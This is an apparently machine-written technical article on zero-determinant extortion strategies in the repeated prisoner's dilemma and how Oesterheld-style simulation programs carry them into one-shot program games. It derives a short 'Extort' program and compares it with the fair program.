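# Zero-Determinant Extortion and Programs That Can Read Each Other's Code

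## The two settings: repeated play and programs that read each other

In game theory, an extortion strategy is a way of playing a repeated game so that whenever the opponent gains something, the extortioner gains several times as much. The opponent cannot change this ratio. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist for the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private and common interest. An opponent who cares only about their own payoff does best against these strategies by always cooperating and accepting the smaller share. Press and Dyson called the wider family zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in their proof that equals zero.

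These strategies work by reacting to earlier rounds. A separate line of research is about players who meet only once and let computer programs decide for them. The programs can read each other's source code before they act, but they have no earlier rounds to react to. Can they still extort?

In theory, extortion can also work between programs that read each other's code. A program can run the opponent's code to find out what it will do, then cooperate in return only some of the time, at a rate that keeps its own gain at, say, three times the opponent's. As in repeated play, the best reply is full cooperation. The extortion is much less certain to succeed in practice, because whoever writes the opposing program may expect the demand and write a program that refuses it.

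### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A simple version is the donation game, which Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, use for most of their analysis: a player who cooperates pays a cost c and thereby gives the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. Take b = 3 and c = 1. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are then these:

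| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Players may also randomise. If player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 with probability y, player 1's expected payoff is 3y − x and player 2's is 3x − y.

They also show why the game is a dilemma. Player 1 controls only x, and raising x only lowers player 1's own payoff, so the best x is zero whatever y is. Player 2 reasons the same way about y, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

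### Repeated play and memory-one strategies

Repetition can change this, because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. It doesn't if both players know which round is the last. In a match of exactly ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players defect there. Round nine then has no influence on round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states the general result that mutual defection is the only equilibrium for one round or a known finite number of rounds, and that cooperation becomes feasible once the players cannot anticipate how long the game will last. The theory of extortion mostly assumes a match that never ends, and takes each player's payoff to be the average per round.

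A strategy for such a match could depend on the whole history, but a memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. That round had one of four outcomes (both cooperated, only the opponent defected, only the player defected, or both defected), so four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, describe the strategy completely. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player with a short one. For any long-memory strategy, some short-memory strategy produces exactly the same average payoffs against that player.

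The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Its four probabilities are 1, 0, 1 and 0. In the donation game, if the opponent defects once after a run of mutual cooperation, it gets 3 in that round instead of 2. If it then goes back to cooperating, it gets −1 in the next round because tit-for-tat defects. Its total for the two rounds is 2, compared with 4 if it had kept cooperating. An opponent who defects for good gets 3 once and 0 in every later round.

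Tit-for-tat also forces both players to earn the same average payoff over a long match. It copies every move one round late, so its count of cooperative moves never differs from the opponent's by more than one. Both players therefore cooperate in the same fraction f of the rounds, and both average 3f − f = 2f. The opponent determines f but cannot make the two averages differ. Extortion also lets one player fix a relation between the payoffs without the other's help, but that relation is unequal.

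### Programs that read each other

In a program game, the players submit computer programs in place of actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs. If player 1 submits program p and player 2 submits program q, player 1's action is p(q) and player 2's action is q(p). Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe this as two games, one in which the designers choose programs and one in which the programs then choose actions. The designers submit their programs simultaneously, without seeing each other's code.

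Tennenholtz named the solution concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), though R. Preston McAfee had studied the same setting twenty years earlier. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that forms a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz had in mind software that acts for people on the internet, such as bidding agents on eBay. He built on John von Neumann's point that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

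Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player has a reason to switch, so cooperation is an equilibrium of the single-round game, which would be impossible if the programs couldn't read each other's code.

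This kind of self-recognition is fragile because it compares programs character by character, and two people who write their programs independently will hardly ever produce the same characters. Caspar Oesterheld, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who has written much of the recent work on the subject, gives an example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs express the same policy, but they defect against each other because their text differs. They would also defect if the only difference were an extra space.

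A better program would respond to what the opponent does and ignore how its code is written. It could run the opponent's program and copy its action. This works if the opponent outputs an action without running other programs, but two programs that copy this way never finish, because each keeps running the other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with itself as that program's opponent, and copies the resulting action. This is the fair program, and the method that makes it stop, a fixed chance of acting without running the opponent, is called grounded simulation.

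When two fair programs meet, each call in the chain has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability one. The average number of nested runs is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 for ε = 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so both players cooperate and get 2.

To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability y when it faces the fair program. It receives the same input whether it is playing for real or running inside the fair program's simulation, so y is the same in both places. The fair program therefore cooperates with probability x = ε + (1 − ε)y, and the opponent's payoff is

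3x − y = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)y.

As long as ε is below 2/3, this rises with y, so the opponent does best at y = 1, where it gets 2. At exactly 2/3 the opponent is indifferent, so it still has no reason to deviate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) gives the same limit of 2/3 for a game whose payoffs are all higher by 1, which doesn't change anyone's incentives. An opponent that always defects against a fair program with ε = 0.05 gets 0.15, and the fair program loses 0.05 because of the repair. A smaller ε reduces this loss but increases the number of nested runs.

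The fair program's choice does not depend on the spacing or wording of its opponent's code. It also cooperates with some programs that work quite differently. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that the fair program reaches mutual cooperation with a program that defects unless it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would give it a payoff of 3.

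This is much like tit-for-tat, as Oesterheld points out. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and copying the simulated action corresponds to every later one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the chain of simulations as a repeated game of random length that takes place inside the programs. Each program has access to only its opponent's last action, so a strategy that also depends on its own last move has no direct counterpart here. But Hilbe and colleagues identify extortion strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move, which is a good reason to think that extortion might also work between programs.

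### A large share and an enforced ratio

Very unequal outcomes are common in program games, so finding one is not enough to establish extortion. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result about which payoffs equilibria can sustain. It shows that a program equilibrium can produce any pair of payoffs the players are able to reach, provided each gets at least the amount the other cannot stop them from getting. In the donation game that amount is 0, because a player who defects never gets less and a defecting opponent can prevent them from getting more.

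In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of an equilibrium in which player 1 cooperates 60 per cent of the time and player 2 always cooperates. With b = 3 and c = 1, player 1 gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and player 2 gets 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Tennenholtz's construction produces this equilibrium by having both players submit the same program text. The program cooperates 60 per cent of the time as player 1 and always as player 2, but defects if the opponent's text is at all different. Player 2 can't gain by submitting another program, because that would bring at most 0. The same construction supports more unequal equilibria, up to the point where player 1 cooperates only a third of the time and player 2 gets 0.

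In this example the larger payoff is exactly three times the smaller, as it could be under extortion, but only because player 2 submitted the expected text. If player 2 instead submits a program that cooperates half the time, player 1's program finds a mismatch and defects, and the payoffs are 1.5 and −0.5. Against an unconditional cooperator they are 3 and −1. A program that enforced a ratio of three would answer the half-time cooperator by cooperating 30 per cent of the time, for payoffs of 1.2 and 0.4. The folk theorem also allows the mirror image, in which player 2 gets 2.4, as well as the equal split and mutual defection. It gives no reason to expect one of these over another, so a player's large share in some equilibrium may just be luck.

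Press and Dyson's results for repeated games suggest a stricter standard. A one-shot program deserves to count as an analogue of their extortioner if it passes three tests:

1. The program fixes a linear relation between the two payoffs, and the relation holds against every program the opponent might submit (leaving aside those that never finish running).
2. Given that relation, the opponent's best reply is to cooperate fully.
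3. The relation favours the extortioner. Measured from the payoff for mutual defection, the extortioner's gain is χ times the opponent's, where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. When the opponent cooperates fully, the extortioner gets more than mutual cooperation would bring and the opponent gets less.

The 60 per cent arrangement shares little with zero-determinant extortion beyond the unequal split. The players' payoffs follow no fixed relation once the opponent changes programs. The arrangement also rewards only one particular program text, so an opponent whose program cooperates fully but is worded differently gets −1.

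The fair program comes closer. As the opponent cooperates more, both payoffs rise along a straight line. For ε = 0.05, the line runs from −0.05 for the fair program and 0.15 for the opponent to 2 for each. The line is the same for every opponent, and full cooperation is the best reply. But the fair program never gets more than its opponent, so it lacks the extortioner's larger gain. Tit-for-tat has the same limitation in the repeated game, and Press and Dyson treat it as the special case of their extortion formula in which χ equals 1.

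## How a player extorts in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Over a long match, a player switches from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, give or take one. Press and Dyson discovered that a player can use this fact to fix a relation between the two payoffs by choosing her switching probabilities carefully. They call this player X ("she") and her opponent Y ("he").

### From four probabilities to a payoff relation

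Each outcome lists X's move first, so cd means that X cooperated and Y defected. X plays a memory-one strategy, and p1, p2, p3 and p4 are her probabilities of cooperating after cc, cd, dc and dd. Y's probabilities, q1 to q4, follow the same order but with his own move first, so he uses q3 after cd.

Together the two strategies determine how likely each outcome is to follow any other. After cc, both players cooperate again with probability p1q1, and X cooperates while Y defects with probability p1(1 − q1). The sixteen probabilities of this kind form a matrix M, with a row for each outcome of the last round and a column for each outcome of the next. The match is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. In a long match the four outcomes normally settle into fixed proportions v = (v1, v2, v3, v4), which satisfy vM = v.

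These proportions determine each player's average payoff. Press and Dyson derive most of their results for any prisoner's dilemma, but their numerical examples use one that pays 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. In that game, X's average payoff is s_X = 3v1 + 0v2 + 5v3 + 1v4, and Y's is s_Y = 3v1 + 5v2 + 0v3 + 1v4.

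The vector v depends on both strategies at once. To separate them, Press and Dyson subtract 1 from each diagonal entry of M, which gives a matrix M′ with vM′ = 0. By Cramer's rule, the entries of v are, up to a common factor, determinants of 3×3 blocks taken from the first three columns of M′. So for any four numbers f1 to f4, the sum v1f1 + v2f2 + v3f3 + v4f4 is, up to the same factor, the determinant of the 4×4 matrix whose first three columns are those of M′ and whose last column contains f1 to f4.

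Adding one column to another leaves a determinant unchanged, so Press and Dyson add the cc column to the cd column. X cooperates in both of these outcomes, and Y's probabilities cancel: p1q1 + p1(1 − q1) = p1. Once the subtracted 1s are included, the second column becomes

(p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4).

X alone controls this column. Adding the cc column to the dc column in the same way produces a column that Y alone controls.

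Now let f be α times X's payoff plus β times Y's payoff plus γ, worked out for each of the four outcomes. The sum is then αs_X + βs_Y + γ, once the proportions are scaled to add up to 1. If X chooses her probabilities so that her column equals f, the matrix has two identical columns, and the determinant of such a matrix is zero. Therefore

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0,

whatever Y's four probabilities are. X can't enforce every relation of this form, because the equations sometimes require probabilities below 0 or above 1.

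### A gap in the proof, and a shorter proof

The determinant formula involves a division, and sometimes the divisor is zero. The mathematician Mike Shulman worked through this problem in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) after Kevin O'Bryant, a reader of his blog, raised it. For example, if both players use tit-for-tat, they cooperate forever, defect forever or take turns exploiting each other, depending on their first moves. The chain therefore has no unique long-run proportions, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The players' average payoffs are still equal in all three cases, as tit-for-tat is supposed to ensure.

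Hilbe and colleagues gave a proof that avoids determinants and closes the gap. Each entry in X's column is a change in her probability of cooperating. After cc or cd she has just cooperated, so the probability goes from 1 to p1 or p2. After dc or dd it goes from 0 to p3 or p4. When these changes are added up over n rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving her probability of cooperating in round n + 1 minus her probability in round 1. That difference is never larger than 1, so the average change per round shrinks to zero as n grows. If the column equals αs_X + βs_Y + γ for every outcome, the long-run average of that expression must also be zero. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, states the result as a theorem that holds against any plan Y follows, including one that uses the whole history.

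Most versions of the theorem assume that the average payoffs converge. Y can prevent this, for example by cooperating and defecting in alternating blocks, each three times as long as the one before. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) removes the assumption by showing that the total deviation from the relation X enforces stays within a constant bound, however many rounds are played. The average payoffs therefore come close to satisfying the relation in a long but finite match.

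### The extortion strategies

An extortioner wants her gain over the mutual-defection payoff P to be χ times Y's gain:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

In each outcome, therefore, the entry in her column must equal φ[(X's payoff − P) − χ(Y's payoff − P)]. The number φ scales the entries down until all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a small enough φ exists for every χ. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and χ = 3, φ can be at most 1/13. Press and Dyson take half of that, 1/26:

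| Last round | X's payoff − 1 | Y's payoff − 1 | First minus 3 × second | Times 1/26 | X cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| cd | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| dc | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| dd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, X's column holds p1 − 1 and p2 − 1, so the probability is 1 plus the entry before it. The strategy is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The last entry is zero for every extortioner because neither player gains anything from mutual defection. This means an extortioner is never the first to cooperate after mutual defection.

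If Y always cooperates, only cc and dc can occur. X leaves cc with probability 4/26 and returns to it with probability 7/26, so the match spends 7/11 of its rounds in cc and 4/11 in dc. Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, and X averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 3.73. X therefore gains 2.73 over the mutual-defection payoff of 1, and Y gains 0.91, which is the three-to-one ratio X wanted.

If Y instead tosses a coin each round, X gets 2.56 and Y gets 1.52, and the gains are again in the ratio three to one. If he always defects, both get 1. Y's play determines how far the payoffs move along the line from (1, 1), but it can't move them off the line. The line ends at the edge of the possible payoffs, between (3, 3), the payoffs for mutual cooperation, and (5, 0), the payoffs when X defects and Y cooperates. Y reaches that end by always cooperating, so this is his best reply, and it also gives X the highest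 payoff her strategy allows.

A different φ would change only how readily X switches, not any of these averages. With φ = 1/13, she would play (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) and enforce the same line.

In Press and Dyson's simulations with χ = 5, a player who improved his own payoff in small steps ended up cooperating fully every time, but they did not prove that this always happens.

### The limits of X's control

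X gains less from each increase in χ. Against a fully cooperative Y, X's payoff is s_X = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and Y's is s_Y = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). At χ = 5, these are 3.94 and 1.59. As χ grows, X's payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and Y's approaches 1. Y could get 1 by always defecting, so X has to leave him more than that if she wants him to cooperate.

X also cannot fix her own payoff. When Press and Dyson set β to zero to try this, the only possible strategy was (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats X's first move forever and does not control her payoff. Whatever she plays, X averages at most 1 against a Y who always defects and at least 3 against a Y who always cooperates, so she cannot hold her payoff at one value against both.

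X can, however, fix Y's average payoff at any value between 1 and 3 by setting α to zero. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, for example, she can hold it at 1 by cooperating with probability 2/3 after Y cooperates and 1/3 after he defects. Each time Y cooperates, he loses 1 but raises the probability that X gives him 3 in the next round by 1/3, and this expected gain of 1 cancels his loss.

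Press and Dyson wrote that they knew of no earlier recognition of zero-determinant strategies, but Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had described part of the family fifteen years before. Their 1997 paper, *Equal pay for all prisoners*, presented simple strategies, now known as equalizers, that give every opponent the same payoff. Csaba Szepesvári, commenting on Shulman's post, traced the idea back to a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about which average payoffs a player can force in a repeated game. Shulman at first doubted that the theorem applied to the prisoner's dilemma. He found the connection plausible after Szepesvári wrote it out, but said he didn't know the theory well enough to be sure. Neither precedent takes much away from Press and Dyson's main discovery, because equalizers do not extort and Blackwell's theorem at most made it possible to derive extortion.

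### Why a longer memory does not free Y

Y can't escape extortion by remembering more rounds than X does. Even if Y bases each move on the last 1,000 rounds, X's next move depends only on the last one, and both payoffs depend only on how often each of the four outcomes occurs. Y cooperates in some fraction of the rounds that directly follow cc, and in some fraction of those that follow each of the other three outcomes. A memory-one player who cooperates with those four frequencies would produce the same proportions of outcomes, and therefore the same payoffs. Press and Dyson compare the rest of Y's memory to a peculiar random number generator.

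Changing strategy from move to move doesn't help Y either, because the relation X enforces between their scores holds against the average of everything Y does. The shorter proof reaches the same conclusion more directly because it assumes nothing about how Y chooses.

All this assumes that X's strategy is fixed. If she is watching and might change it, Y has a reason to defect until she lowers χ, and Press and Dyson then regard the match as an ultimatum game. Shulman points out that holding out like this is itself a long-memory strategy, which looks like one short-memory strategy for a while and then like another. It can help Y only if X responds to more than the last round. If she has "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, and left her strategy running unchanged, holding out only hurts Y.

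X gains no power from a longer memory either. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, studied games in which later rounds count for less. They proved that if a player can enforce a payoff relation with any strategy, however complicated, she can enforce it with one that looks back a single round. This strategy depends on the opponent's last action and the probabilities with which the player chose her own.

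### Whether extortion defeats tit-for-tat

Shulman admired the paper, but he wrote his post because he was annoyed by commentators who claimed that Press and Dyson's strategies "trump Tit-for-Tat" or that unfairness had triumphed after all. He thought they confused outscoring an opponent in one match with earning a high total across many. Tit-for-tat became famous in computer tournaments in which many strategies meet and the highest total wins. It never outscores its opponent by any meaningful margin, but it does well because many of its matches are full of mutual cooperation. An extortioner often outscores its opponent, but the payoffs in those matches tend to be low.

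An extortioner gains nothing against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat makes the two players' average payoffs equal, while the extortioner makes her gain over the mutual-defection payoff χ times her opponent's. Both conditions hold only when each player gets the mutual-defection payoff. Two extortioners end up there for the same reason. Shulman allows that an extortioner can exploit some opponents that tit-for-tat can't, particularly those who adapt to improve their own payoff, but a player who always defects can exploit some of those opponents too.

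Sesh Nadathur, a reader of the post, objected that a zero-determinant strategy had scored higher than tit-for-tat in a tournament run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. Shulman replied that this strategy was a generous one, which bears the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation, and that his complaint was about extortion. The extortioner in the same tournament came second to last on points. Nadathur also suggested that some extortioners might cooperate after mutual defection and so break the deadlock with tit-for-tat. Under the formula, however, an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, as the bottom row of the table shows.

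Shulman is right about populations, but his argument doesn't affect the theorem. Press and Dyson's claim is about X's payoff relative to that of one opponent who adapts while X keeps her strategy fixed. Their paper's title refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent", which made it easy to read the claim more broadly.

### Strategies that react only to the opponent's last move

In the donation game, a player can extort with even less information, using a reactive strategy, which ignores the player's own last move. It cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and with probability q after the opponent defects. Hilbe and colleagues showed that every such strategy is zero-determinant in this game.

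To see why, suppose Y cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds. X responds one round later, so over a long match she cooperates in a fraction

x = q + (p − q)y.

Her payoff is 3y − x and his is 3x − y. Since x is a linear function of y, both payoffs are too, so all the payoff pairs Y can produce lie on one line. The timing and pattern of his cooperation make no difference.

For extortion, set q to zero, so that x = py and both gains vanish when Y never cooperates. The condition 3y − py = χ(3py − y) then gives

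p = (3 + χ)/(1 + 3χ),

or (b + χc)/(c + χb) for any benefit and cost. At χ = 3 this is 0.6. X cooperates 60 per cent of the time after Y cooperates and never after he defects. The payoffs are 2.4y for X and 0.8y for Y, so full cooperation brings 2.4 and 0.8. As χ grows, p falls towards 1/3 and Y's best payoff falls towards 0.

Ueda's bound is easy to check for this strategy. Over any number of rounds, X's expected total payoff minus three times Y's equals 6 times the probability that Y cooperates in the last round, minus 10 times the probability that X cooperates in the first. This difference always lies between −10 and 6, so after 1,000 rounds X's expected average payoff is within 0.01 of three times Y's.

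The argument works because the payoffs in the donation game depend only on how often each player cooperates. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they also depend on how often the two cooperate in the same round. The extortioner must then remember her own last move. For example, the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) cooperates with probability 11/13 after cc but 7/26 after dc. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat (χ = 1) is the only reactive strategy in the extortion family.

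### Matches that may end

Real matches end, so the usual model has each round followed by another with probability w, which makes the average length 1/(1 − w) rounds. A player's payoff is the average of the expected payoffs in each round, weighted by the chance of reaching that round. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) shows that extortion is still possible in this model if w is high enough, but X must defect in the first round.

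One round has no effect on the average payoff in an endless match, but every round counts when the match may end. Suppose X cooperates first and Y always defects. In the donation game, X loses 1 and Y gains 3 in that first round. X can't recover the loss, because Y will never give her anything, so her gain is negative while his is positive, which violates the relation. To rule this out, she must never cooperate with a player who has never cooperated with her. She must therefore defect on the first move and after every round of mutual defection.

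If X starts with a defection, she can extort only when the game is long enough on average. For χ = 3, she must cooperate in 60 per cent of the weighted rounds when Y always cooperates. The first round, in which she defects, has a weight of 1 − w, so the rounds in which she can cooperate have a total weight of at most w. Extortion at χ = 3 therefore requires w to be at least 0.6, which means an average of at least 2.5 rounds. The reactive extortioner makes up for the first round by cooperating more often later, with probability 0.6/w after Y cooperates. At w = 0.9 that probability is 2/3. At w = 0.6 it is 1, and X's strategy is tit-for-tat with a defection as its first move.

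For other extortion factors, the minimum w is (3 + χ)/(1 + 3χ), which falls as χ rises. A larger χ can work in a shorter match because X needs to cooperate less. No extortion is possible when w is below the ratio of cost to benefit, here 1/3, and at exactly 1/3 it would require an infinite χ. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the corresponding limit is 1/2, and χ = 3 requires w of at least 9/13, or about 0.69.

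At the other extreme, χ = 1 would require w = 1, so Dimou and McAvoy conclude that tit-for-tat can enforce equal payoffs only in endless matches. The first move is again the obstacle. For equal payoffs in the donation game, X must cooperate exactly as much as Y does. She would have to open with defection against a Y who never cooperates and with cooperation against a Y who always does, but she has to move before she knows which she faces.

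Ichinose and Masuda also proved that, apart from zero-determinant strategies, the only memory-one strategies that hold the two players' payoffs to a line are those that cooperate with the same fixed probability in every round. These can't take the place of zero-determinant strategies. In the donation game, each time Y cooperates against such a player, he loses 1 and she gains 3, so the line slopes downwards and Y does best by never cooperating.

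## A one-shot program that enforces the same payoff ratio

A chain of simulations resembles a match of random length, and Oesterheld used this to turn strategies for repeated games into one-shot programs. The fair program is his translation of tit-for-tat, and the same method can turn the reactive extortion strategy into a program.

### Turning a strategy into a program

Oesterheld's method builds a program from a strategy that has an opening move and a response to the opponent's last move. The program makes the opening move with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with itself as that program's opponent, and responds to the resulting action as the strategy would respond to a last move.

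When two such programs meet, the deepest call makes an opening move, and each call above it responds to the move below. Only the top call's move affects the payoffs, whereas in a repeated game every round does. If both programs use the same ε, the average payoffs still agree, because a chain contains exactly t calls with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1), which is also the weight of round t in a match that continues with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, tit-for-tat loses an average of 0.05 in such a match against a player who always defects, and the fair program loses the same average amount in a single play.

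Oesterheld proved that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on. One property he discussed with Filan is exploitability, which is how much more the opponent can get than the player. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an opponent that cooperates with probability y gets 4ε(1 − y) more than the fair program. The gap is therefore at most 4ε, and the same limit applies to tit-for-tat in the corresponding match.

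The method can't translate win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger, because the program gets only one past move of the opponent. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the player's own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, while grim trigger defects forever once the opponent has defected. A program could run itself as well as the opponent to recover its own last move, but then most calls would start two more. Cooper and colleagues worked out that, for any ε below 1/2, a process that branches like this finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5 per cent for ε = 0.05.

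Their solution is to decide in advance how deep the simulations will go. Each program receives a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. Two numbers come before 0.02, so the program acts as if two rounds had already taken place. To reconstruct those rounds, it runs both players' programs on the sequence starting from 0.02, which makes them play their opening moves, and then on the sequence starting from 0.31, which makes them play round two. No simulation can go deeper than the count, so the process ends, and the program can respond to the whole history. Many of the calls are duplicates, and for small ε the average running time is infinite unless the programs store and reuse results.

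How much this achieves depends on whether the programs share random numbers. If both programs receive the same random sequence, Cooper and colleagues recover essentially all of Tennenholtz's folk theorem and add payoffs that require the players to coordinate their moves. If each program has only a private sequence, it has to simulate its opponent using its own numbers, so the simulated opponent follows the same probabilities as the real one but may take a different action. In some games this rules out equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

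The donation game isn't one of them, because each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on her own action and another that depends on the other player's. Suppose a player is supposed to cooperate but defects with a small probability q. This gains her q on average. The other program detects the defection with probability at least q(1 − ε) and punishes it by withholding a benefit of 3, so she loases about 3q. Cooper and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, private randomness is enough to support any reachable payoffs that leave both players better off than punishment would.

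So payoffs of 2.4 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2 can be an equilibrium between programs that never compare source code. Player 1's program would cooperate in three of every five simulated rounds, player 2's would always cooperate, and each would punish any deviation. Like the same split under Tennenholtz's construction, this equilibrium doesn't enforce a ratio when the opponent cooperates less. An extortionate program has to respond in proportion to how much the opponent cooperates, and Oesterheld's simpler method is enough for that.

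### The extortion program

Suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability y. Player 1's program can hold the payoffs to the ratio χ by cooperating with probability κy, where

κ = (b + χc)/(c + χb),

which is the same number as the reactive extortioner's probability of returning cooperation in an endless match. For b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 3, it is 0.6. The program that achieves this is very short:

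```
Extort(opponent):
    with probability 0.4, return Defect
    otherwise, return opponent(Extort)
```

The extortion program runs its opponent once, which produces cooperation with probability y, and copies the result 60 per cent of the time. It therefore cooperates with probability 0.6y without having to calculate y, and the payoffs are 2.4y and 0.8y, as in the endless match. This holds for every program that player 2 can submit, provided it finishes running, and she does best with one that always cooperates against the extortion program. The extortion program therefore meets all three conditions for a one-shot counterpart of Press and Dyson's extortioner.

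No published version of this program seems to exist. The derivation here combines Oesterheld's translation with the reactive extortion strategy that Hilbe and colleagues described.

In Oesterheld's terms, the program is tit-for-tat that opens with defection and has an ε of 0.4. The corresponding match continues with probability 0.6, the lowest value that allows extortion at χ = 3 in Ichinose and Masuda's model. Programs that correspond to longer matches can enforce the same ratio, but they take longer to run. With ε = 0.1, for example, the program would run the opponent 90 per cent of the time and return cooperation with probability 2/3, so it would again cooperate with probability 0.6y.

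To enforce a different χ, we only need to change the probability that the program defects outright. At χ = 5 it defects outright half the time, and if its opponent always cooperates, the program gets 2.5 and the opponent gets 0.5. At χ = 1 it would never defect outright and would always copy its opponent's move, so two of these programs would run each other forever.

The extortion program differs from the fair program mainly in what it does when it doesn't look at the opponent:

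| Opponent's program | Fair program (ε = 0.05) and opponent | Extortion program (χ = 3) and opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2, 2 | 2.4, 0.8 |
| Cooperates half the time | 0.975, 1.075 | 1.2, 0.4 |
| Always defects | −0.05, 0.15 | 0, 0 |

A fair program involves a trade-off between losses to defectors and long chains of simulation, but the extortion program does not. Its outright defections lose nothing against a defector, and they also end the chain and produce the unequal split.

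Two fair programs get 2 each. When a fair program meets the extortion program, it cooperates with probability y = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6y, so y is about 0.12. The fair program then gets only 0.09, and the extortion program gets 0.28. With a smaller ε, both of these payoffs fall towards 0, as they do when an extortioner meets tit-for-tat in an endless match. Two extortion programs get exactly 0 each.

Player 1's choice is also not always a best reply. Against a program that cooperates with everyone, player 1 would get 3 by defecting. The extortion program controls the relation between the payoffs, but whether its author should submit it depends on what the other author submits.

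### The same ratio with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0

In the game that Press and Dyson used for their examples, a program doesn't enforce a constant payoff ratio by cooperating with a fixed fraction of its opponent's probability. Suppose that fraction is 7/11. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the program gains three times as much over mutual defection as the opponent does. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, the program gains 1.52 and the opponent gains 0.61, a ratio of about 2.5.

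As in the repeated game, these payoffs also depend on how often both players cooperate at once. If the programs act independently and cooperate with probabilities x and y, player 1 gains −x + 4y − xy and player 2 gains 4x − y − xy. Making the first three times the second gives 13x = 7y + 2xy, so

x = 7y/(13 − 2y).

When y = 1, player 1 cooperates with probability 7/11, and the payoffs are 3.73 and 1.91. When y = 1/2, the probability is 7/24, and the payoffs are 2.56 and 1.52. In the repeated game, the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) produces the same average payoffs against a player who always cooperates and one who tosses a coin, respectively. Player 2's gain over mutual defection is 5y(3 − y)/(13 − 2y), which rises with y up to y = 1, so full cooperation is still the best reply.

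A program can cooperate at this rate without calculating y. It chooses among three procedures at random:

- with probability 7/13, it runs the opponent and copies its action;
- with probability 2/13, it runs the opponent, starts again from the beginning if the opponent cooperates, and defects if the opponent defects;
- with probability 4/13, it defects.

The program cooperates through the copying procedure with probability 7y/13. It restarts with probability 2y/13, and after a restart it cooperates with probability x. Therefore x = 7y/13 + 2xy/13, which is the equation above. Each pass leads to a restart with probability at most 2/13, so the program almost never makes more than a few passes.

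Restarting replaces the extortioner's memory of her own last move, which Oesterheld's translation can't supply. When the program restarts, it draws a new action, much as if it had run itself. It restarts rarely enough that the calls don't multiply. For other extortion factors χ, the probabilities of the three procedures are (4 + χ), (χ − 1) and (2χ − 2), each divided by (1 + 4χ).

### Why extortion requires randomness

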